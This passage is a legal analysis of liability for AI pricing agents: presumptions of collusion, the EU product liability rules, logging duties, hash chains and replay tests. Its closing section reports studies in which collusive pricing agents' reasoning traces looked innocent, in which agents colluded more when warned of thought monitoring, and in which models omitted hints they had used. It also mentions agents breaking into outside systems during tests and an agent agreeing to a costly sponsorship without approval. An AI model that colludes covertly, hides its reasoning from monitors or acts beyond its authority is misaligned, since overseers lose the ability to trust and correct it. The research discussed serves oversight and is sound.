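Mehta, a law student in India, proposes two broader presumptions. One would presume an agreement between competitors when a firm subscribes to a shared pricing system knowing that its direct rivals use the same system to optimize their prices. Unlike under S. 232, the claimant would have to prove this knowledge to trigger the presumption. But such knowledge is weak evidence of an agreement if the vendor advises each client separately. The proposal is more convincing for vendors that pool private data, which are Mehta's main concern.

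The other, which Mehta credits to unnamed Cambridge scholars, would not require a shared system. If prices in a market run by algorithms stayed at a level typical of a cartel, the law would presume a concerted practice. Each firm would then have to explain in simple terms how its program reached those prices through legitimate competition, for example by responding to a change in supply.

Mehta argues that a firm which introduces a program it cannot explain should bear the consequences. Otherwise, firms could avoid liability by leaving their pricing to software and learning as little as possible about it. This is a strong reason to make operators investigate their agents, but a weaker reason to presume a concerted practice, because failing to understand a program is different from cooperating with a competitor.

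The rule would also be hard to apply. A court would need a reliable estimate of the competitive price to decide whether prices resembled a cartel's, and sellers would then have to explain software whose behaviour experts still dispute. The honest managers in Southtown could lose under this rule, as they could under any presumption based on prices alone. It would be more accurate to treat their failure as a breach of a duty to test and correct pricing software.

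### Fairness and accidental use

Mehta recognises the main objection to holding firms responsible for autonomous software, which is that it may punish them for practices they did not intend. S. 232 leaves some room for honest mistakes, but ignorance is hard to prove. A shop may have no document showing that it did not know how its vendor trained a model. The vendor may change the model after the shop signs the contract, or an employee may paste a competitor's confidential price list into the pricing tool without telling anyone.

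Requiring claimants to prove a seller's knowledge would give sellers a reason not to question their vendors, so removing that requirement has a legitimate purpose. A better solution is to tell sellers what to ask. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed judgment for Willow Bridge requires the landlord to obtain a certificate of compliance from the vendor before using most third-party pricing products. A general statute could exempt sellers that hold such a certificate from the presumption, unless they had reason to doubt it. The vendor, which knows what data it uses, would be responsible if the certificate was false.

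Sellers also need time to fix a problem after they discover it. RealPage had 180 days to bring its products into line with most of the data restrictions, but S. 232 has no grace period for a seller that learns that a tool it already uses relies on private data. The bill would take effect 90 days after enactment, which may help existing users but not sellers that discover the problem later. A short grace period, perhaps 30 days to stop using the data or change software, would protect a seller that acts promptly without letting one that knows about the problem keep using the data for months.

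A revised presumption for shared software might read:

> In a civil action under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the court must presume that competing sellers agreed to exchange information if the claimant proves that they used the same pricing system during the same period, and that the system used current nonpublic data from one of them to make recommendations to the other. A seller may rebut the presumption by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it neither knew nor could reasonably have known of this use of data, that it set its prices independently, or that it objected and stopped using the system within 30 days of learning of this use of data.

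Under this wording, the hotel that rejected every recommendation could defend itself, and the presumption would not apply to the Southtown managers. Customers of hotels that knowingly relied on each other's private data would no longer have to prove a secret promise, but they would still have to show that the exchange harmed competition. The presumption would also not cover the Northtown managers, because they made their agreement in person and their programs share no data, so their customers would still need evidence of the meeting.

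## Presuming defect and causation under European product liability law

In price-fixing cases, a presumption can lead a court to find an agreement that never existed. Product liability law largely avoids this danger because it does not depend on what anyone agreed or intended. A person burned by an exploding kettle has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this rule to software and makes both the defect and its role in the harm easier to prove.

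The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law, replaces a directive from 1985. It covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, if an update or continued learning substantially changes an older AI system, it counts as a new product, so an agent sold in November 2026 could later come under the new rules.

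### From a plausible claim to a presumed defect

Under Article 10(1), the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software manufacturers usually hold most of the evidence about defects, so Article 9 gives claimants a way to get it.

Claimants must first present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The defendant then has to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The plausibility requirement resembles the American pleading standard but is stricter in that it requires evidence, while a US complaint needs only allegations. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order a company to present technical evidence in a form the other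 side can understand, even if that means compiling a new document.

Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume a fact in the claimant's favour.

| Provision | Condition | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence" under Article 9 | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
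| 10(2)(c) | "An obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect" | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or causal link, and shows that it is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

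Under Article 10(5), the defendant has the right to rebut any of these presumptions.

The first presumption puts a company that withholds a log at a disadvantage, but a company that never kept one has nothing to disclose. The European Union partly addresses this in the preamble by treating a missing logging function as a breach of a safety requirement where a law such as the EU AI Act requires logging. The rule on obvious malfunctions is close to *res ipsa loquitur*, and the preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

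Article 10(4) matters most for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning and cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that explaining them is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty.

An ordinary presumption lets a court infer one fact from proof of another, for example that a letter arrived because it was posted. Article 10(4) instead lets the court treat a defect as proved once the defect is shown to be likely, so it works more like a lower standard of proof. How much lower depends on the country. Suppose a court normally requires 90 per cent certainty and takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent. A claimant who establishes a 70 per cent probability of a defect would lose under the ordinary rule, but Article 10(4) would give her the presumption. Where courts already decide by a preponderance of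 the evidence, the same reading of "likely" would barely help her.

The Directive does not define "likely" as a percentage or specify how strong a rebuttal must be. The preamble describes Article 10(4) as "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", which is accurate because the claimant still has to show that the defect is likely. The presumption of a defect that applies when a company fails to disclose its evidence is closer to a true reversal, because the claimant does not have to show that a defect is likely.

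### How far member states have got

In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since joined the first group, with its parliament passing a law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

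The delay matters to claimants because they normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country implements the Directive, they have to rely on national courts to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The national versions may also differ, although member states must not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the Directive allows it. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the claimant's "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which could make the Article 10(4) presumption easier to obtain there. The courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

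### Two agents and a lost photo collection

Suppose a customer installs two AI agents from different companies. The first frees space on her laptop by deleting files that already have a backup. The second keeps the backup identical to the laptop by deleting any file from the backup that is no longer on the laptop. The first agent finds her family photographs in the backup and deletes them from the laptop. The second then deletes them from the backup. The photographs are lost, even though both agents did what their makers designed them to do.

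This does not clear either company, because a design can be defective. Under Article 7, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that customers are likely to use alongside the product. It is easy to foresee that customers will use a clean-up program alongside a backup program. The backup company is in the weaker position, because the court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. The customer therefore has a good chance of proving a defect in at least the backup agent without relying on a presumption.

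The presumptions add little in this version of the case. If both companies hand over their records, neither has failed to disclose, and both agents may comply with every safety requirement. The customer could call the loss an obvious malfunction, but each company would reply that its own agent worked perfectly. If the backup agent were defective, Article 10(3) would support a presumption that the defect caused the loss of the files, but the logs would probably show that anyway.

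In a harder version of the case, two agents are built on language models and exchange messages. The clean-up agent asks whether the photographs are safe, the backup agent replies that they are, and each then deletes its copy. Experts disagree about whether the question was ambiguous or the answer was wrong. Article 10(4) seems designed for cases this complex, but a court has to apply it to each product separately. Suppose the judge sees a 40 per cent chance that only the clean-up agent is defective, a 40 per cent chance that only the backup agent is, and a 20 per cent chance that neither is. One of the companies has probably sold a defective product, but if "likely" means more than 50 per cent, the court cannot presume that either agent is defective, and the customer loses.

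If she can prove a defect in one agent, Article 13 prevents its maker from reducing its liability on the ground that the other company's conduct contributed to the loss. If both agents are defective, Article 12 lets her recover the full amount from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. If only one company refuses to disclose its records, the court presumes a defect in that company's agent alone. This rule encourages companies to cooperate, but it may leave the loss with the company that handled the lawsuit worse, regardless of which agent was at fault.

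The customer's position also depends on who combined the agents. If the laptop's manufacturer sold it with both agents installed, they are components within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in either. The customer can then argue that the laptop as a whole failed to keep her files safe, without identifying the faulty agent. But according to the Directive's preamble, a backup company does not take responsibility for other agents merely by letting them connect, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit them. The Directive therefore helps the customer least when she chose the combination herself, or when one agent found and contacted the other.

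Either company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the problem in advance. Article 11 allows this defence if the defect could not have been discovered given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company that never tried its agent with common backup programs cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence is more plausible for a failure that occurs only when particular versions of two rarely combined agents interact. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether.

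A presumption designed for interactions would apply when the customer proved that two products caused the loss together and that people could be expected to combine them. The court would then presume a defect in both. Each company could rebut this by showing that its agent took reasonable precautions, such as checking that another copy existed before deleting a file. The presumption would sometimes make a careful company pay for a careless one until it recovered the money, and no company can test its agent with every other agent. It would still be fairer than leaving the customer with the loss just because the two companies blame each other. Member states could not easily add this presumption to their product liability laws, because the Directive fixes the level of protection.

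### The losses it leaves out

Even a customer who wins may receive little for her photographs. The Directive covers destroyed data and the cost of restoring it, but she may have no financial loss if she can download another copy for free. She can claim for the photographs' sentimental value only if national law compensates that kind of loss. If she also used them for work, she can claim nothing for them under the Directive, because it excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. By contrast, it covers damage to physical property, such as a laptop, unless she used it exclusively for work.

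Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, and only for death, personal injury, damaged property or lost data. The preamble specifies that "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss without any of these, does not trigger liability by itself. Most overcharges are pure economic loss. The bookseller's customers paid too much, but the books did not injure them or damage anything they owned, so they could not claim under the Directive even if they proved that both pricing agents were badly designed.

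The same limit applies to agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable without fault when the agent hurts someone, but not when it only loses their money. Victims may still have a claim under contract law or other national rules, which the Directive leaves in place.

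A pricing statute could nevertheless adopt the disclosure rule. If a vendor refused to reveal which data its software used, a court could presume that the software used rivals' confidential data. This is safer than presuming a conspiracy, because the presumption covers only what the vendor refused to reveal.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (COM(2022) 496, September 2022), would have covered many of the excluded losses. It dealt with claims based on fault, meaning intentional or careless conduct. It applied to any type of victim, including businesses, and any type of damage that national law recognised.

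The Commission argued that victims of AI could find it too difficult or expensive to identify who was at fault and show how that fault had led to the system's output. It also expected member states to pass conflicting laws if the EU did nothing. In a 2020 survey, 43 per cent of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market.

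Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, a category with extra duties under the AI Act. A person still considering a lawsuit could have applied for disclosure if the company had already refused her request. If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

Article 4 dealt with the next step, from the breach to the system's output. The court would have presumed that link if three conditions were met:

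1. The claimant proved, or the court presumed under Article 3, that the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant proved that the output had caused the damage.

For example, if a company ran a system outside its permitted area and it caused damage there, the breach had probably influenced the output, whereas a failure to file a document with the authorities probably had not. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

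This would have given the owner of the lost photographs only limited help. Her two agents would probably not have counted as high-risk, so she could not have used Article 3 to obtain their records. She would have had to prove a breach of duty, such as releasing the clean-up agent without testing it alongside common backup programs. The court could then have presumed that this omission led to the deletion, even if nobody could explain the agents' exchange. A professional photographer could have used the same rule for lost business files.

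The proposal did not exclude overcharges, but the bookseller's customers would have had to prove the breach of a duty intended to protect them from high prices. The ban on cartels might be such a duty, but to prove its breach they would have had to prove coordination that they could not see.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), by Cristina Frattone, identifies another gap in the proposal. The preamble suggested that the proposal did not cover damage from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or a recommendation. Frattone objects that people often rely heavily on such recommendations. For example, a hotel manager may accept a suggested room rate every day. The exclusion could have left much pricing software outside the proposal. Frattone also criticises the proposal's vague thresholds, but thinks its withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

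### Who opposed it, and who wants it back

Before drafting the proposal, the European Commission received 233 responses to a public consultation. Consumer organizations strongly supported an easier burden of proof, no-fault liability and compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered no-fault liability disproportionate. Businesses were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, especially small and medium-sized firms, but they warned against shifting it completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as a compromise and left no-fault liability for a later review.

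The compromise did not win enough support from the institutions that had to approve it. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that EU governments generally lacked interest because the revised product rules would already cover software. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, shared the concern about overlap but thought there were enough loopholes to justify continuing. In May 2025, the Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

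By then, the Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October 2025 in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*.

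Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The Commission had originally promoted it as a way to prevent this. Her argument had some merit, because the proposal let member states adopt rules more favourable to claimants and define fault themselves. But without the directive, they can also set different rules on the burden of proof.

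The argument resumed in October 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Virkkunen has likewise said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

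The testing incidents expose a gap in the product rules. A developer can avoid liability by proving that it had not placed the agent on the market or put it into service. Even without that defence, a company whose systems the agent damaged could not claim for its own losses. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer and fine it, but a fine does not compensate the company.

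## Requiring logs and disclosure, and checking what they prove

A court can penalise a company for withholding records only if the company kept some. Discovery in an American lawsuit, disclosure under the EU's product rules and most ways of rebutting a presumption of agreement all depend on a record of what the pricing agent saw and did. A legislature that wants such records to exist must decide who has to keep them, for how long, and who may see them.

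### The report that S. 232 would require

Section 3 of S. 232, the U.S. Senate bill with the presumption of agreement, would let the Attorney General or the FTC demand a written report on a pricing algorithm from any firm that uses or distributes it. The firm would have 30 days to answer unless the agency allowed longer. The power would not depend on suspicion or on private data, so the two booksellers with separate programs would have to answer too. The report would have to state:

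1. who developed or distributed the algorithm, with contact details;
2. whether it sets prices autonomously, and whether a person reviews its decisions;
3. the rules or processes it uses to arrive at a price;
4. all the data it uses, including training data;
5. where that data comes from, and how and how often the firm collects it;
6. whether it charges customers different prices for the same product, or pays workers differently for similar work, and on what basis;
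7. any changes to the algorithm between the request and the report's certification.

The chief executive, chief economist, chief technology officer or another officer of similar authority would have to certify the report under penalty of perjury. This gives that officer a strong reason to question the engineers before signing. Certification helps less with the third item, because an officer whose firm uses a learning program may truthfully certify a vague answer.

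The report's main weakness is that the firm would write it after the request arrived. S. 232 does not require anyone to keep logs, and the seventh item covers only changes made after the request. A seller that replaced its program a month before the request would have to describe the new program, even though the old one set the suspicious prices.

The agencies would have to keep these reports confidential, so customers would not receive them, but the agencies could use them in litigation. Section 6 of the bill would help customers more directly. It would require firms with annual revenue of at least $5 million to tell buyers that an algorithm sets or recommends the price, and to name any outside company that developed or distributed the algorithm. Guests who saw the same vendor named at several hotels would have a first fact to put in their complaint.

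### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

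Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

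Even then, the logging rules will not cover most pricing agents. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions pricing only once in Annex III, for life and health insurance sold to individuals. Annex III does not list agents that price books, hotel rooms or petrol.

Six months would also be too short for most price-fixing cases. The California drivers who sued over petrol prices in June 2026 complained about prices going back to June 2022, and six months of logs would have covered an eighth of that period. Authorities can demand a provider's logs, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can order the operators it supervises to retain data. But it may use what it collects under these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which gives customers no right to see the logs.

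### When the log is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in December 2015, governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the rule and the drafting committee's explanation. The rule applies only if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, such as excluding related evidence or letting the jury hear about the loss.

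The most severe measures are to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, to tell the jury that it may or must presume this, and to decide the case against that party. A judge may use them only after finding that the party lost the information on purpose, to keep the other side from using it in the lawsuit.

Suppose a bookseller's system erases its pricing logs after 30 days. If she had no reason to expect a lawsuit, she had no duty to preserve them and the rule does not apply. If customers sued and she forgot to turn off the deletion, the judge can repair the harm but cannot infer that the logs would have hurt her case. For that inference, the judge must find that she let the deletion continue so that her customers could not get the logs. This leaves customers who could not discover her intent about pricing with the burden of proving her intent about the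 deletion.

This second intention is often easier to prove. A deletion may have a timestamp and a user account, and a judge can infer intent if a manager erased a year of logs the day after receiving a complaint. The National Law Review described early decisions under the new rule in which courts inferred intent from gross negligence, or found it without evidence of a guilty state of mind. But if an AI agent deleted the logs to free storage, there may be no human intention to find.

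Before 2015, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference against a party that lost evidence through mere carelessness, according to *Rule 37(e) The New Law of Electronic Spoliation*. The drafting committee rejected this because a party can carelessly lose evidence that would have helped it. It also wanted to stop firms from spending too much on preserving data out of fear of sanctions. Both reasons are sound, but the rule leaves sellers free to record little before a dispute begins.

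According to EDRM's text of the committee note, breaching a separate retention law does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for the lawsuit. A statute that requires pricing logs would therefore need its own penalty for missing logs.

### Making the operator bear the risk of a missing log

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a much stricter approach for harm caused by AI agents. Whoever controls an agent's logging would have to keep tamper-evident records of its prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. Missing, selective or self-serving logs would count as evidence of a defective design and could justify an adverse inference or a shift in the burden of proof.

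In one of Yao's examples, an agent's user wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least attend meetings around it. While the user slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log can establish whether the software asked him about the payment and whether he approved it. Yao considers checking a log more practical than trying to read the user's mind or the model's internal activity. The likely defendant controls the log, so Yao argues that courts should not treat a missing log as neutral.

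This would cover the seller that never kept a log, which Rule 37(e) does not. But Yao writes about accidents and financial losses, where a defective design can itself create liability. Price-fixing requires an agreement, and poor logging is not one. An honest Southtown manager may have bought software that recorded nothing.

The likelihood ratio helps determine when to draw an inference from a missing log. Suppose, with invented figures, that no law requires logs, and that 60 per cent of independent sellers and 75 per cent of coordinated ones lack a complete log. A missing log then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If a clear duty to keep logs reduced those shares to 5 and 40 per cent, the ratio would be 8. A legislature should therefore impose the duty first and allow the inference only for periods after it takes effect. Even a ratio of 8 would raise starting odds of 1 to 9 in favour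 of an agreement only to 8 to 9, so a missing log alone would not make an agreement more likely than not.

When a record is missing, it would be safer to presume only what that record would have settled, such as whether the software used rivals' private data. The same applies when a vendor refuses disclosure.

### Checking a log offered in rebuttal

A seller that has a log may offer it to prove that its agent set prices independently. The judge should first check whether the log contains enough to support that conclusion.

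| Part of the log | What it should contain | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings behind each price | One product name can cover many versions |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Every past wording, with the date and author of each change | The seller produces only the current wording |
| Inputs | The data itself, with its source and time of arrival | The log names a data feed but not what the feed contained |
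| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other software) | Each request and the answer | A vendor's tool may return a price based on rivals' data that the seller never sees |
| Messages to other agents | The full text, sender and recipient | An innocuous message may hide information, or the agents may use a channel that nobody logs |
| Human overrides | The recommended price, the final price, who changed it and why | A click on "approve" does not show that anyone considered the price |

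Ordinary software logs often cover human decisions least well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear delegation and oversight. A hotel that subscribed to a shared system but rejected every recommendation would need a record of those decisions to defend itself.

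The judge can test whether the log is complete only by comparing it with a record that the seller does not control. Suppose a marketplace recorded 9,000 price changes by a bookseller in three months, but her log contains only 8,730. If the missing 270 are scattered across the period, a technical fault could plausibly explain them. If 240 of them fall in the week when prices rose, the log does little to support her defence. A model supplier's invoices can serve the same purpose as the marketplace's record if they show how many requests the seller's agent made.

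Getting the log admitted as evidence is easier than establishing what it proves. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person certify a machine-generated record or a copy of electronic data. The certificate helps show that the record is genuine, but not that the logging program recorded everything that matters, so the judge still has to examine the log's contents.

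### How a hash chain protects a log

A seller might also change the log after a dispute begins, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a secure method, nobody can in practice find a different text with the same hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

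1. The logging program calculates a hash of the first entry, "09:00, price $14.00", and gets 7c1e.
2. It puts 7c1e at the start of the second entry, "10:00, price $14.50", and calculates a hash of the whole entry, which is b04a.
3. It puts b04a at the start of the third entry and continues in the same way, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. At the end of the day, it sends the latest hash to an independent body, which cannot read the prices from it.
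5. During a lawsuit, an expert recalculates the chain and compares the result with the hash that the independent body received.

If the seller changes the first price to $13.00, its hash is no longer 7c1e and the chain breaks at the second entry. She could recalculate every later hash to repair the chain, but the last one would not match the one she had already sent away. Without that outside copy, she could rewrite the whole log and nobody could tell.

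The chain protects only what went into it. The seller could still record a false entry, leave out a message or alter the day's entries before sending the hash. Sending the hash more often reduces the last risk, and the marketplace's own records help with the other two.

### Replaying decisions without the rival's data

If a log records everything the agent received, an expert can also rerun the same decisions without a rival's data and see whether the prices change. Consider a hypothetical vendor that admits its software received a rival hotel's private occupancy figures but denies that they affected its recommendations. An expert could test that claim by replaying 1,000 recorded recommendations with those figures removed.

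| Version of the test | Average recommended rate |
|---|---|
| Original log | $160.00 |
| Replay with the same inputs | $160.30 |
| Replay without occupancy data from a distant hotel | $159.90 |
| Replay without the rival's occupancy data | $148.10 |

The second row checks that the replay reproduces the agent's original behaviour. The third checks whether removing any data at all disturbs the software, and the removal in that row makes almost no difference. Removing the rival's data lowers the average by $12.20, so the vendor's claim is wrong.

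This does not yet prove collusion, because a hotel that learns its rival is full may raise its rates to earn more from the remaining demand. The expert should therefore separate the nights by how full the rival was. Suppose the rival was nearly full on 400 nights, and removing its data lowered the rate by an average of $8. On the other 600, when the rival had many empty rooms, removing the data lowered the rate by an average of $15. The average across all the nights is still $12.20. A competing hotel would normally have more reason to cut its rate when a neighbour has rooms to fill. If data showing those empty rooms raised the rate instead, the vendor has much more to explain.

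Language models complicate the test because their output is usually partly random, so identical inputs may produce different recommended prices. Suppose repeated runs of one decision vary with a standard deviation of $10. This variation could easily hide a $12 effect on a single price. The typical error is 10 / √1,000, or about $0.32, for an average of 1,000 independent decisions, and about $0.45 for the difference between two such averages. A fall of $12.20 between the averages is then far too large to be chance. To study one disputed price, the expert would have to run that decision many times with and without the data.

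Retired models are a more serious problem. A supplier may withdraw the version that set the disputed prices, and a replay on its successor tests a different agent. The court should give such a replay little weight, because models given similar instructions behaved very differently in the pricing experiments. A seller that rents a model over the internet cannot keep a copy, so a statute could require the supplier to preserve old versions or to run a standard set of replays before retiring one. If a program keeps learning, the operator would also have to save its state at regular intervals.

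Even an exact replay can miss some of the effect of sharing data. If the developer trained the model on rivals' private data, that data still influences the model after it is removed from the inputs. Earlier data-sharing may also have raised the recorded market prices. The replay measures the immediate effect on each recommendation, which may be smaller than the effect on the market over several years.

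The vendor should not run the only replay, since small choices about what to remove can change the result. A neutral expert could run one and answer questions about it in court. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the federal rules committee decided not to advance it and any version is more than three years from taking effect.

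### What a perfect log can and cannot rule out

Suppose the Southtown booksellers produce complete logs, protected by a hash chain. The logs contain no messages between the agents, no private data and no instruction to match the other shop or keep prices high. This is strong evidence that the agents did not carry out an agreement between their owners.

The logs would also help customers in Northtown, where the managers deleted their messages but built the agreed minimum price into their software. If the logs showed that both managers added the same minimum to their system prompts on the same afternoon, the customers would have evidence that a price chart could not provide. The managers could avoid this by adding their minimums weeks apart and writing down a plausible business reason for each, since a log of an agent's actions would not include the managers' private conversations.

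Even a perfect log cannot prove that the Southtown agents were not colluding tacitly. It might record that one agent saw its rival's public price fall by $1 and cut its own an hour later, which could be either a punishment or ordinary competition. The model's written reasoning, if the log includes it, may suggest a motive, but whether that reasoning is reliable is a separate problem.

The log would still be a good defence under section 1, which allows tacit collusion, but not under a law that required sellers to prevent their software from holding prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement.

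### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Pricing logs contain information useful to competitors, including a seller's costs, sales forecasts and the exact conditions under which it will cut its price. Giving each bookseller the other's logs could therefore make it easier for them to coordinate. The judge can restrict the logs to outside lawyers and a neutral expert, and have the expert report only the answers to specific questions, such as whether any private data reached the agent. S. 232 would exempt its reports from public records requests, and the AI Act requires authorities to keep the logs they obtain confidential.

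Logs may also contain personal data, particularly if the agent offers different prices to different customers. An operator can replace names with codes and store the key to those codes separately, for less time than the logs. The operator should replace the names before adding an entry to the hash chain, because erasing a name afterwards would break the chain.

The cost of keeping logs depends mainly on how much the agent reads. A shop that reprices 10,000 books every hour makes 240,000 decisions a day. If each decision took 5 kilobytes to record, a figure invented for illustration, the logs would take up 1.2 gigabytes a day, or about 440 gigabytes a year, which is easy to store. A language model that reads a long price history for each decision could need many times more, though the operator can save space by storing each piece of data once and having later entries refer to it. Searching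 the logs for a lawsuit is likely to cost far more than keeping them.

Small shops could not easily build such a system themselves. A statute could place most of the duty on vendors and model suppliers, who already process the data and can spread the cost over many customers. Shops would then have to keep records only of what their suppliers cannot see, such as who overrode a recommendation and why.

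## Judging reasoning traces and interpretability evidence

A log can record that a bookseller's agent cut its price an hour after its rival did, but not why. To show that the agent did not collude, the seller may therefore offer the court its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) or interpretability evidence (findings from methods that read a model's internal activity). An honest seller may have no other way to explain her prices. But both kinds of evidence can suggest that an agent did not collude when it did, so the court needs to know how often that happens.

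### Traces that stayed the same while behaviour changed

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports the most direct test for pricing. The researchers altered the behaviour of two DeepSeek-R1 agents in the simulated pricing game, moving it from nearly competitive (a profit gain of 0.013) to strongly collusive (0.781). They gave the agents' traces to a judge model, and the probability it assigned to collusion stayed between 32 and 34 per cent throughout.

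In case a poor judge had missed the signs, the researchers repeated the test with seven models from several developers as judges. They measured how likely each judge was to answer "yes" and also asked it for a score from 1 to 10. None of the seven tracked the change. On average, the scores fell slightly as the agents became more collusive, although that could be chance. An expert relying on any of these judges would have given the court much the same report about competitive agents as about collusive ones.

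This result is limited because the agents ran on a small model with seven billion parameters, and the researchers changed its behaviour with an artificial intervention that an ordinary seller would not use. An agent that learned to keep prices high on its own might write about it more openly. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, for example, the agents' notes did affect what they charged. The DeepSeek experiment shows that a trace can look equally innocent across very different behaviour, but it does not show that this is common.

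Some of the study's details support using traces as evidence. More collusive behaviour went with more discussion of raising prices in the traces (a correlation of 0.771, with a 4.2 per cent probability of a result this strong by chance). The researchers measured three themes, so this result may still be a fluke, but it suggests that an expert should look for specific reasoning about prices instead of asking whether a trace seems collusive.

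An explicit instruction to collude also clearly changed the traces. But when the researchers gave agents only a hint that cooperation pays, and warned them that someone would monitor their thoughts, the agents colluded significantly more than without the warning and their traces looked about the same. The traces were therefore better at revealing the firm's instructions, which a complete log would contain anyway, than what the agent worked out for itself.

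### How often models leave out what influenced them

Chen and colleagues measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. If a pricing agent mentioned a rival's confidential data as rarely, most of its traces would omit the data even when the data had changed the price.

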